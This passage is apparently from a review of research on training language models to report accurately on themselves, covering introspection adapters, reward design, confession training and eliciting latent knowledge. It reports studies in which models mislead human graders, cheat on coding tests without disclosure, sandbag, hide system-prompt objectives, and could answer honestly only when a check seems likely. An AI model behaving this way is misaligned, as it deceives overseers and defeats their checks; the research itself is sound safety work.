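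Guo and colleagues count this in favor of their hypothesis. But 53% agreement is below the level at which coupling collapsed in the rewriting experiment. The results probably differ because the rewriting experiment used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) five times as high. They note that even many random errors did little harm at the lower rate. The 70% threshold from that experiment therefore shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

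Varying the learning rate also produced direct evidence against the hypothesis. Higher rates made the model drift further from the behavior its labels described, which should have weakened the coupling. Instead, the gap between Self and Orig widened, because both scores fell but Orig fell faster. At the lowest rate, where the model drifted least, there was no gap. Guo and colleagues suggest that large adjustments may push the network to reuse its existing mechanisms for answering, but they leave the question open. In the abstract of the conference version, they write that coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay similar to the behavior, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

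Most of the experiments adjusted all of the model's weights. With LoRA adapters, coupling was absent at widths up to 80, appeared at 96, and grew stronger as width increased to 256, the largest tested. Many researchers use far narrower adapters. Atkinson and colleagues, for example, used a width of 8. Coupling also appeared in four other models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so it isn't unique to Qwen3-8B, but a developer shouldn't assume it will occur. The safest course is to rerun the model after training, find the cases where its behavior has changed, and score the reports on those cases separately.

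### Changes that come from other training

Companies usually train a model on many things at once, and they may most want it to report the side effects. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behavior, then changed that behavior with more training. Guo and colleagues mixed the two kinds of training.

In one test, they added nonsense questions, such as how a fictitious "Lomar schema" labels a crystal, and trained the model to give arbitrary answers without including any explanations for them. Afterwards, the model correctly reported the effect of a hint on 90.5% of the nonsense questions from its training and 79.8% of new ones. On the new questions it simply followed the hint, so the difficult part was reporting which option it would have picked without the hint. A second model, which had the same explanation training but had never seen the nonsense questions, did no better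 than chance at explaining the first model's answers.

They then used more realistic material, including ordinary chatbot conversations, warm and empathetic replies that raise sycophancy, and direct refusals of harmful requests. In all four combinations they tried, the model's behavior shifted and its reports fitted the new behavior better than the old. General ability mostly declined only slightly, but the model trained on refusal explanations and general web text lost 6.7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and about 5 on GSM8K.

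Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single task with a fixed form of question. A model that learned to report on hints was never asked about its refusals or why it wrote a strange story. The training also needs examples in which the model's behavior varies. In the refusal data, a description of the user almost never turned compliance into refusal, so the model never learned to report that change. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request whatever the user's role can score well by always reporting "no change".

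Reports can also change in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Vaugrante and colleagues retrained their harmful GPT-4.1 models on correct trivia answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, average measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, compared with 0.07 for the original models. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, compared with 0.04 for the original models. The ratings had returned most of the way to their original level, while the behavior had returned less than halfway. The two scales aren't equivalent, and the behavioral score counts only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. The largest model recovered much better than the two smaller ones. Nobody had trained these models to report on themselves, but the result is a good reason to measure how far reports move as well as in which direction.

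Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, train directly on side effects. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, mostly for purposes unrelated to safety, and ran each on 1,523 safety prompts. A grading model scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. For each of 13 categories, such as violence or cybercrime, the label came from

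shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of its base model.

Each label here is a measured change, whatever the fine-tuning was for. This avoids a weakness of earlier introspection adapters, some of whose labels described habits that the models never showed. The researchers also gave their adapter separate access to the base model's activity and to the difference fine-tuning made. They report that the trained adapters worked on new models and new safety categories, and that the version with separate access generally did better than a standard adapter. However, when they traced how it reached a verdict of "safer" or "riskier", they found that the main influence was the output of the base model's late layers. The adapter may therefore rely partly on what the base model already represents about a category, which wouldn't reveal what fine-tuning changed.

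### Overlap between deciding and reporting

All of these tests require knowing what the model does. Atkinson and colleagues looked for a sign of accurate reports that could be found without reading the reports. They compared an early version of their Qwen3-32B model with the late version, whose reports had become accurate, and suspected that only the late version used the same internal information both to choose and to report.

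To check, they added a small adapter to the early model and another to the late one, and trained both on the choices of a single new character. They repeated this with different characters and kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the late model reported accurately. Next they estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices, by turning the adapter up gradually from zero and attributing the change in output to its parts. They did the same for the reports. This gave two lists of numbers, a for choosing and b for reporting, which they compared by

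overlap = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

An overlap of 1 means the same parts matter in the same proportions, and 0 means the two patterns are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate group, but on layer 49 in the other group.

Atkinson and colleagues confirmed this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task came back. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is better evidence than the overlap score alone because it shows that the parts used for choosing also drive the reports.

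The replication on Gemma 4 had mixed results. Accurate reports again emerged without report training, but only in some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model. Unlike in Qwen, they didn't emerge later than good choices. In the accurate run that the researchers examined, the preferences again depended on earlier layers.

### Could overlap vouch for a report that nobody can check?

Scores vary too much within each group to classify a single adapter reliably. The standard deviation was 0.26 for accurate reporters and 0.10 for inaccurate ones. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a cutoff of 0.28 would pass about 59% of the accurate adapters and 2% of the inaccurate ones. A high score would then be good evidence that an adapter reports accurately, but a low score would be only weak evidence that it doesn't. Atkinson and colleagues interpret their results the same way.

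Even that probably overstates how well overlap identifies accurate reports. Every accurate adapter was on the late model and every inaccurate one on the early model, so the score may partly reflect how long the underlying model had trained. A further experiment avoids this problem by comparing 100 characters within the early model, whose reports were accurate for some characters and not for others. The correlation between overlap and accuracy was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. An auditor would usually have one model and many reports and want to know which to believe, and so far overlap is of little help with that.

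A high overlap score wouldn't prove that a model's reports are accurate. A model that deliberately misstates its preferences may draw on its real ones to do so, and would then use much of the same machinery as an honest model. Conversely, Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate adapter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe. Overlap is evidence about where a report comes from, so it is most useful alongside a test of whether the report is true.

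The method could still help when a behavior is easy to produce but the report is hard to read, for instance because the model writes it in an unfamiliar code. An auditor could set a cutoff using reports that can be checked, then apply it to similar reports that can't. But the calculation needs two tasks, one in which the model shows the behavior and one in which it reports on it. For "Did my suggestion change your answer?" the first task is the quiz. For "Did you want to please me?" researchers would first have to agree on what counts as the model wanting something, because otherwise they would have no computation to compare with the report.

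## How a reward for accurate reports can favor plausible ones

Training makes a model produce more of whatever earns reward. A developer who wants true self-reports can only reward the ones that a grader accepts as true, and graders make mistakes. A model can therefore earn reward without using any information about itself. It can guess the most common answer, describe a typical model, repeat the errors in its training labels, or write whatever sounds right to the grader.

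### Guessing the most common answer

If users' suggestions change a chatbot's answer in only 20% of cases, the chatbot will be right 80% of the time if it always denies their influence.

The same problem can occur even when a model scores well. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and checked which concept it named. The model named programming in 99.7% of the trials where programming was injected, but also in 43.0% of trials with other concepts. It named love in only 38.9% of the trials where love was injected, but that was 8.1 times as often as when it wasn't. A report of love was therefore much better evidence of what had been injected than a report of programming. The models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) detected that something had been injected but couldn't identify it, and defaulted to concrete, pleasant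 words such as "apple". If "apple" were often the correct answer in training, a reward for naming the right concept would strengthen that habit.

One remedy is to balance the labels, as Cheah and colleagues did with their word insertions, so that a fixed reply earns only half the reward. But the labels must also be balanced within any group of questions that the model can recognize. If suggestions mostly change answers to hard questions, a model can earn more than half the reward by reporting that its answer changed on hard questions and didn't change on easy ones.

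Training on balanced data also misrepresents how common an influence is. Suppose a model reports an influence in 80% of the cases where there is one and in 20% of the cases where there isn't. On balanced data, 80% of its reports of influence are correct. When suggestions influence the model in only 20% of cases, half of those reports are correct.

Training also needs negative cases, in which the correct report is that nothing happened. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses sham interventions as negative cases when it tests models. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters without negative cases, and the adapters reported habits that ordinary models did not have.

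A third remedy is to reward stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule, under which a reporter earns most on average by stating the probability it really believes. *Self-CTRL* has an example. The researchers taught a model to simulate flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own name and its own probability of heads, then asked for those probabilities. The reward was the log-likelihood of the model's own flips. If the model's coin lands on heads with probability p and the model states q, the average reward per flip is

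p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p. For a coin that lands on heads 80% of the time, stating 0.8 earns −0.50, hedging with 0.5 earns −0.69 and exaggerating with 0.95 earns −0.64.

The researchers measured success by R², which is 1 if the stated probabilities match the model's flips exactly and 0 if the model states the average probability for every coin. For coins that had appeared in the earlier training only as flips and were then used in reward training, R² rose from −0.23, which is worse than stating the average, to 0.65. It reached 0.64 for ten coins left out of the reward training. The scoring rule doesn't force a model to use information about itself, since a model with only the average to go on still scores best by stating it. But the rule gives a higher score for using any further information the model can find.

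Permission to abstain helps for a similar reason. If a correct report earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a false report costs c, then a model that is right with probability p gains by reporting only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of c = 3 for a wrong report, the model should report only if it is at least 75% sure. With no penalty, it should always guess. The penalty works only if the model's confidence is related to its accuracy, which isn't guaranteed. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, stated confidence predicted whether a report was correct in only two of eight models, and the better of the two had an AUROC of 0.647, where chance gives 0.5.

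### Describing a typical model

A description that fits most chatbots will usually fit the one being trained, so it earns reward too. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models already have this kind of general knowledge. One sign that a model is relying on it is that an outside model can describe the model as well as it describes itself. Another is that models that behave differently give the same reports.

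Another sign is that a model confesses to something it didn't do. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a control model with no implanted quirk, which still confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals. In these confessions, the model repeated a familiar story about what a misaligned AI wants. The confessions shared a general theme of maximizing engagement and collecting data, and the wording of the question largely determined the details.

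*Did you lie?* (2026) measured such false confessions for four traits that nobody had trained into the models. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of relevant replies, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 40 questions per trait. Some of the confessions may also have been true, since one of the traits was making up citations, which language models sometimes do without being trained to.

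Researchers can counter generic reports by asking about facts that general knowledge can't predict, as Plunkett and colleagues did with their random weights. For natural behavior, a developer could have an outside model answer the same questions, then choose a training set on which that model is right only half the time. A generic report would then earn no more reward than a coin flip. Keeping only the questions the outside model gets wrong would be a mistake, because on yes-or-no questions the trained model could learn to say the opposite of what is typical.

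### Labels that are wrong or incomplete

When a label is wrong, training rewards a false report that matches it over a true one. Labels can be wrong because they are outdated, which can also make the results look better than they are. Cheah and colleagues computed their labels before training, and they warn that some of the improvement they measured may have come from the model's decisions drifting toward the old labels rather than from better reports.

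Random label errors do limited harm because they contain no pattern for the model to learn. Systematic errors do more harm, because if labelers overlook every influence of a certain kind, they train the model to deny such influences.

Labels can also be too incomplete to separate a good report from an empty one. In a second experiment in *Self-CTRL*, Llama 3.1 8B stated rules for when it refuses requests, and a jury of language models scored whether its responses followed the rules. Early versions often ended up saying that the model's principle was to "be safe". That may have been true, but it would not help anyone predict what the model would refuse.

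The researchers asked for rules that named what the model would and would not write, and gave the jurors conflicting ethical outlooks so that they would disagree over a vague rule. They also found that the training data needs both requests the model would fulfill and requests it would refuse. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly everything, so there were few refusals to test its rules against, and a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

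These measures worked well for Llama. An outside model read Llama's rules and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse if the rules were true. Before training, Llama refused 36% of them, and after training on explanations it refused 92%. It complied with 99% of the requests that it should accept if the rules were true. This is better evidence than the jury's scores because it compares the rules with what Llama did.

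### Rewarding useful errors

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) show how a reward that needs no human judgment can still encourage false claims. One network, the verbalizer, reads an activation h from a language model and describes it in words. A second network, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description z alone, and the verbalizer's reward is

r = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

where ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's guess. The verbalizer is a separate network, so its descriptions aren't self-reports, but the case is useful because researchers have counted what it invents.

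This training did not reduce false claims. The developers of NLAs had expected it to, because deleting a true claim from a description hurts the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and had a language model check each claim against the text that had produced the activation. By the end of training, 78% to 84% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet a reader who saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. As reconstruction improved during training, unsupported claims became more common and the writing got worse.

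In one case the source text said that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they convey that the passage reveals someone's real name, which probably helps the reconstructor more than leaving the name out. (The 78% to 84% may overstate the falsehoods, because a correct claim about what the model was going to write next would also lack support in the text so far.)

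*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes between identifying an activation and describing it. A passport number, for example, identifies its holder without describing them. The paper cites an experiment in which descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, even though simple classifiers were better at determining what the activations were about.

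Lek and colleagues found that the original reward can also fail to reward honest but partial information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, as do all four directions. The description therefore doesn't improve the reconstructor's best guess, and it receives no extra reward. The researchers' alternative gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, so that ruling out possibilities improves its guess. This kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims. The researchers warn that it may still reward unsupported wording, because it also rewards predicting activations rather than truth.

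### Graders who judge by how a report sounds

When the grader is a person or a model trained to imitate people, training can teach a model to exploit the grader's weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve. The researchers used it to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

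| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the outputs barely more correct. The model that answered questions invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The other model wrote less readable programs that passed the tests people tried but still failed harder ones. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they were not being lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people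 far less often when their outputs were wrong. The likely cause is therefore the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

These models were small and are now old, and the judges had limited time. Their task was still easier than grading self-reports, because they could look up an answer in the passage or run a program. Someone who reads "your suggestion did not affect me" has no evidence beyond the sentence. The best remedy is to give the grader experimental records, such as the results of rerunning the question without the suggestion. The records help only with claims the experiments tested, so the grader should also be able to mark a claim as unsupported instead of deciding whether it sounds true.

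### A worked example

Consider two reporters, with numbers chosen only for illustration. Reporter A reads its own state and is right 70% of the time. Reporter B can't read its state but guesses well, and is right 50% of the time. (Research on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting models to report what they know, contrasts a similar pair.) The grader accepts every true report, 10% of A's false reports and 60% of B's. If each accepted report earns 1, a reporter with accuracy a whose false reports pass at rate f earns on average

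a + (1 − a)f.

A's reward is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.73, and B's is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.80. Training would therefore favor B, although about 96% of A's accepted reports are true, compared with 62.5% of B's.

B earns more because its errors are harder to spot, not just because the grader is lenient. If the grader accepted A's and B's false reports at the same rate, A would always earn more, unless the grader accepted everything. It seems reasonable to assume that B's errors are harder to spot, since B reports what is probable, while A may make odd mistakes about itself. The 60% isn't extreme either, since people accepted 65% to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers in the question-answering experiments above.

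Now suppose the developer scores a random share k of the reports against ground truth, so that false reports among them earn nothing. The average reward becomes

a + (1 − k)(1 − a)f,

which is 0.73 − 0.03k for A and 0.80 − 0.30k for B. A earns more once k exceeds 0.07 / 0.27, or about 26%. A developer who can check only 5% of reports could get the same effect by making each checked report count about seven times as much as an unchecked one. Improving the grader would also work. Even with no checks, A earns more if the grader accepts fewer than 46% of B's false reports.

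### When the model can tell which reports will be checked

The 26% threshold applies to a reporter that behaves the same way whether or not anyone will check. Reporter C instead reads its own state when a question looks checkable and guesses plausibly when it doesn't. It earns 0.70 on the share k and 0.80 on the rest.

| Share checked | A, always reads itself | B, always guesses | C, switches |
|---|---|---|---|
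| 10% | 0.727 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| 50% | 0.715 | 0.650 | 0.750 |
| 90% | 0.703 | 0.530 | 0.710 |

C earns 0.07(1 − k) more than A, so it has the advantage at any level of checking below 100%. Only half of C's unchecked reports would be true, but the developer would not notice, because the checks would show 70% accuracy, just as they would for A.

A developer who can check any report in a class, but not all of them, can prevent some of this by choosing at random which ones to check after the model has written them. The model then can't tell from a question whether its report will be checked. But reports on questions without ground truth can't be checked at all, and those questions are easy to recognize. "Would you have answered water?" and "Did you want to please me?" differ in subject, and a model could learn to treat them differently. The reward calculation shows that doing so would earn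 more reward, but not that training will produce this behavior.

### Leaving reports out of the reward

A developer might try to avoid these problems by rewarding only success at the task and not grading the model's account of its work. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this approach. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to admit when it had failed at an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it with a reward only for solving the puzzle, and repeated this 20 times.

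The 20 models solved similar shares of the puzzles (34% to 49%) but admitted very different shares of their failures (26% to 90%). They falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures. In 19 runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, that range was 2% to 59%. Tiny differences were enough to cause this variation. In the most extreme case, ten runs continued from the same half-trained model and differed only in the later random sampling, but their final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

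The average admission rate fell only slightly, from 67.7% before training to 62.8% after, so the reward did not consistently push the models toward concealment. Honest reporting drifted because nothing in the training kept it stable. The same happened to a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question," which models used in 90% of replies after some runs and never after others. When the researchers tied the phrase to an explicit marker in the prompt, the models used it correctly after nearly every run. Penalizing the model for departing from its original responses when it failed also made the admission rate more stable, but it made the 1.5B models worse at the puzzles. A developer should therefore measure honesty again after every training run, even if the method and the task scores stay the same.

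Leading models also leave things out of their reports. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied coding agents that cheated on tests. In 97% of 467 cheating episodes, the agent recognized in its reasoning that the test conflicted with what the user had specified. The agents at least partly disclosed the cheating in 55% of episodes, but knew about the conflict and didn't disclose it in 34%. They misrepresented the code in 22%. The agents had the information they left out, so a better incentive might help.

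### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI tried to provide that incentive with a second output, called a confession. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, OpenAI prompts it to list the instructions the answer should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and mention any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats keeps that reward and earns a second one for admitting that it cheated.

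In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess averaged 4.4%. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. It would be 8.8% if the model broke its instructions in half the cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth. OpenAI says that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. It shows results for false confessions, in which the model admits to something it didn't do, in a chart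 but gives no rate in the text.

The judge that scores confessions has no ground truth, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honest confessions should still get more reward than lies. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a hack, so hacking gets more reward on average. When the model confesses, a lie might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model can easily show how the hack works, and the judge can easily confirm it. If the judge accepts the honest confession more than 50% of the time, confessing honestly gets more reward on average than lying.

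In the worked example, the researchers expect true reports to pass so reliably that clever false ones can't pass more often. In one experiment that supports this, they deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with answers like the letter above, so its answers got worse even as the judge rated them higher. Yet its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly 100% of its violations.

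This is encouraging, but the hacks may also have become easier to recognize as the model relied on them more. Comparing the model with a copy trained on the same weak reward for answers, but not on confessions, would show how much the confession reward added. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from greater honesty. If the model usually fails to confess because it is confused, training may mainly be making it more thorough. More thorough confessions are useful, but a longer list of faults is more likely to include false ones.

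### Faults that a judge cannot verify

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was much more likely to say that it had broken an instruction by doing so. The training made little difference when the model hadn't misbehaved, because its reports in those cases were already mostly correct.

The results were worse for sandbagging. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it gave them to stay below the score that would block its release. A judge can confirm that an answer is wrong, but has much less evidence about why the model gave it.

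Confessions also often did worse than written reasoning at revealing the influence of a hint or bias. Barak and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the tests measure influence rather than wrongdoing. The same limit would apply to the photosynthesis quiz, where a judge who sees only the transcript could accept a false denial as easily as a true admission.

Because the judge needs no labels, developers can ask for confessions throughout reinforcement learning instead of only in special safety exercises. This makes it harder for a model to learn that honesty is rewarded only in settings that look like tests. A model could still treat different kinds of question differently, and Barak and colleagues note that it might confess honestly only to what people thought to ask about.

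A model that confesses can also use the activations from its original answer, which an outside monitor lacks. The researchers had not yet tested whether this makes it more accurate about its own transcripts than about another model's. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training adjusts the same weights that produce ordinary answers, so it could change the behavior the model is supposed to confess. The paper instead trains a separate adapter to report honestly and keeps it off while the model answers. This protects the answers from the training, but a grader must still be able to tell the adapter's true reports from merely plausible ones.

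## Whether accuracy carries over to reports that cannot be checked

Training on self-reports requires answers that someone can score, and no one can score a model's answer to "Did you want to please me?" Developers can only hope that a model trained to answer checkable questions truthfully will answer this one truthfully too.

### The hopeful argument

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) explain why it might be reasonable to hope that accuracy carries over to reports that cannot be checked. They want evidence about states that would matter morally if an AI system had them, such as pain, desires and conscious experience. Researchers rely heavily on self-reports to study these states in people. Perez and Long don't accept current models' self-reports as evidence, because a model that writes "I am in pain" may be imitating human text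 or repeating what its developer rewarded.

One proposal is to train a model on many kinds of questions about itself that have known answers. Some concern its abilities, such as whether it could do a task with a given tool. Others concern its internal processes, such as whether it checks for wheels when it decides whether a picture shows a car. The developer trains the model on some categories of question and tests it on others. For example, the model might practice applying the concepts "uncertainty" and "task performance" to itself, and the developer would then test it on "internal representation" and "influenced your answer". A model that passes has learned to apply new concepts to itself correctly, so it might do the same with "desire".

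The model could also answer such questions from what it has read about AI. To measure this, Perez and Long suggest training a control copy on similar questions that need no introspection. Where the main model learns to answer "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?", the control copy gets the same question without "your". The developer then asks both whether they have some state, such as a desire. If the main model says yes with probability p and the control copy with probability q,

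odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)].

With illustrative values of p = 30% and q = 10%, the ratio is about 3.9. Perez and Long would count a ratio above 1 as introspective evidence for the state. Such a ratio might also arise because thousands of questions about "you" had made the model more likely to talk about itself as a person, so the control questions need to match the others closely in style.

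They would believe the reports more if the model answered consistently, if slightly different versions of it agreed, and if it kept its answers when given counterarguments. Interpretability, the study of a network's internals, could add support. For example, on some theories, suffering involves a drop in the reward a system expects. If reports of suffering coincided with such drops, each would be stronger evidence of suffering, though both could still be misleading.

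Perez and Long are not confident that the plan will work, and they say it can't persuade anyone who is already certain that no machine could be conscious.

### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had already described how a plan of this kind could fail. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. The developers add a second part, the reporter, which can use the predictor's internal work to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter only on simple cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer truthfully when they can't.

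Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

People judge the simple cases correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. But when a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there. Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel 2% of the training cases, the translator is marked wrong on those cases, while the simulator copies the mistakes and gets a perfect score.

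Labels from someone who knows more than the observer may not be enough to make a reporter accurate where nobody can check. A person could produce such labels by secretly tampering with the camera and then labeling the result. Self-report researchers do much the same when they implant a habit or inject a concept and then ask the model about it. Christiano and colleagues argue that a reporter trained this way could learn to simulate a better-informed person, one who considers every trick a human could have played. That reporter would answer correctly about any tampering people can arrange but still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.

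For self-reports, the equivalent would be a model that predicts what an experimenter would find. It could report correctly on hints, habits and injections. But no experiment settles whether it wanted to please the user, so it might answer that question with what people would find believable.

Christiano and colleagues look for any case in which a training method could fail, so their argument shows only that failure is possible. They say it isn't obvious which reporter the training would produce. They also consider only plain facts about the outside world. A model's wants are harder to report on, because even a perfect translator would need to know which internal state the word "want" refers to.

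### What decides between them

Perez and Long's hope depends partly on whether a model learns one reporting mechanism for all questions about itself or a separate skill for each kind. Suppose that a separate skill costs c in training effort, while a shared mechanism costs S once plus t for each kind of question that it has to connect to. For k kinds of question, sharing is cheaper when

kc > S + kt, or k > S / (c − t).

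With S = 20, c = 5 and t = 1, sharing gives the lower total once there are more than five kinds. If t is as large as c, it never does. Nobody has measured these quantities, and training doesn't always find the solution with the lowest total, but the formula shows why Perez and Long want many varied questions. It also shows a gap in their plan, because even a shared mechanism needs a new connection for "desire", and no training example rewards making the right one.

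Earlier results give little sign of a single mechanism behind self-reports. The models in Bozoukov et al. seemed to learn a separate self-description with each habit, and those in Cheah et al. hardly transferred their skill from one kind of insertion to another. The models in Doi et al. did transfer a skill, but mainly between styles of explanation that all relied on it.

The hopeful argument also depends on which reporter is easier to learn. Pretraining includes an enormous amount of human writing about wants and feelings, so a model can already do most of what the human simulator does before it is trained on self-reports. Translation is probably easy to learn when the fact is close to the output, as when a model works out its own next word and reports one letter of it. It is likely to be much harder for a state that has no ordinary name. The argument is therefore strongest for questions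 that resemble the training questions and weakest for the ones that Perez and Long most want to ask.

### How far accuracy has carried over

The table orders some earlier results by how far the test was from the training.

| What is new in the test | Result |
|---|---|
| Data | Binder and colleagues' models predicted properties of their answers on unseen datasets with about 49% accuracy (GPT-4o and Llama), up from about 33% and 26% |
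| Properties of the model | GPT-4o's reports of preferences that Plunkett and colleagues had not implanted rose from a correlation of 0.46 to 0.71 |
| Kind of question | Karvonen and colleagues' models got better at judging hints; Binder and colleagues' GPT-4o got no better at judging whether it would be right; Hahami and colleagues' 1B model did little better than chance, on average, at comparing injections |
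| Model | Shenoy and colleagues' adapter helped an investigator succeed on 59% of unfamiliar models, against 53% with the next-best tool, but it also invented habits |
| No ground truth | No score is possible |

The order is only rough, since accuracy can carry over more easily to a new model with a familiar habit than to a familiar model with a new habit. With Shenoy and colleagues' adapters, for example, models described new habits of familiar kinds much better than habits of other kinds. Accuracy carries over fairly reliably to new data and new properties, but inconsistently to new kinds of questions.

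We can't fill in the last row by extending the trend. When nobody can check a model's reports, its accuracy might fall a little further, or it might fall sharply because the model answers in a different way.

### From admitting mistakes to admitting hidden objectives

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, ICLR 2026) found unusually strong transfer to a new kind of question. Its method, self-report fine-tuning, trains a model to make factual mistakes and then admit them. (Chloe Li's group is not the one that trained Llama to explain its own features.)

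Researchers wrote 385 high-school questions in 12 subjects and used each one twice, once followed by a correct answer and once by a false one. In each case the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model answers honestly. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these 770 short conversations, including the false answers, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them. On new questions, the fine-tuned model answered wrongly 39% of the time. When they gave it an answer and asked whether that answer was true, it was right 96% of the time. The original GPT-4.1 scored 98%, so the training did not teach it to recognize mistakes.

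They then tested it on four long tasks unrelated to school questions. Except in control runs, the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions to the model, contained a hidden objective and an order to keep it secret. In one task, an assistant that booked flights had to favor American Airlines even though its flights cost far more. In another, an assistant that planned a day trip had to share someone's location with an outside email address indefinitely. After each run, the researchers asked the model to choose between two statements, one of which was an admission of hidden goals.

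They scored the replies by

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the hidden objectives that the model admitted, FP the admissions when there was nothing to admit, and FN the objectives it denied. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted anything and scored 0. After training, the model scored 0.98. It also gave away what the objective was. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details, and the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task, compared with none before training.

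The false-alarm rate is less certain than the headline score. The paper gives it as 0% to 1%, but the counts in its appendix include 22 and 21 false admissions out of 200 (about 11%) on two of the tasks, and none on the other two. Those counts give an overall F1 of 0.96, so they may come from a differently worded version of the question. The difference matters when most of the models being audited have no hidden objective. If one model in a hundred had one and 97% of those admitted it, about half of all admissions would be true at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only about one in six at the 5% average that the counts imply.

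### What the training changed

The model's objective was written in the prompt, so it did not need to examine its own internal states to answer. Li and colleagues also tested the trained model on transcripts that the original GPT-4.1 had produced. It did worse on these than on its own transcripts, but still far better than the original model. The result therefore doesn't depend on privileged access, since one model can report another's hidden objective by reading the same text. Training mostly made the model more likely to disclose what it had read.

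When Li and colleagues trained the model only to admit mistakes, without also training it to make them, it revealed no details of its objectives. They also tried very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Most of the transfer disappeared when the training admissions matched the truth, which required the model to call its own answer false, but much of it came back when the admissions matched what the model apparently believed.

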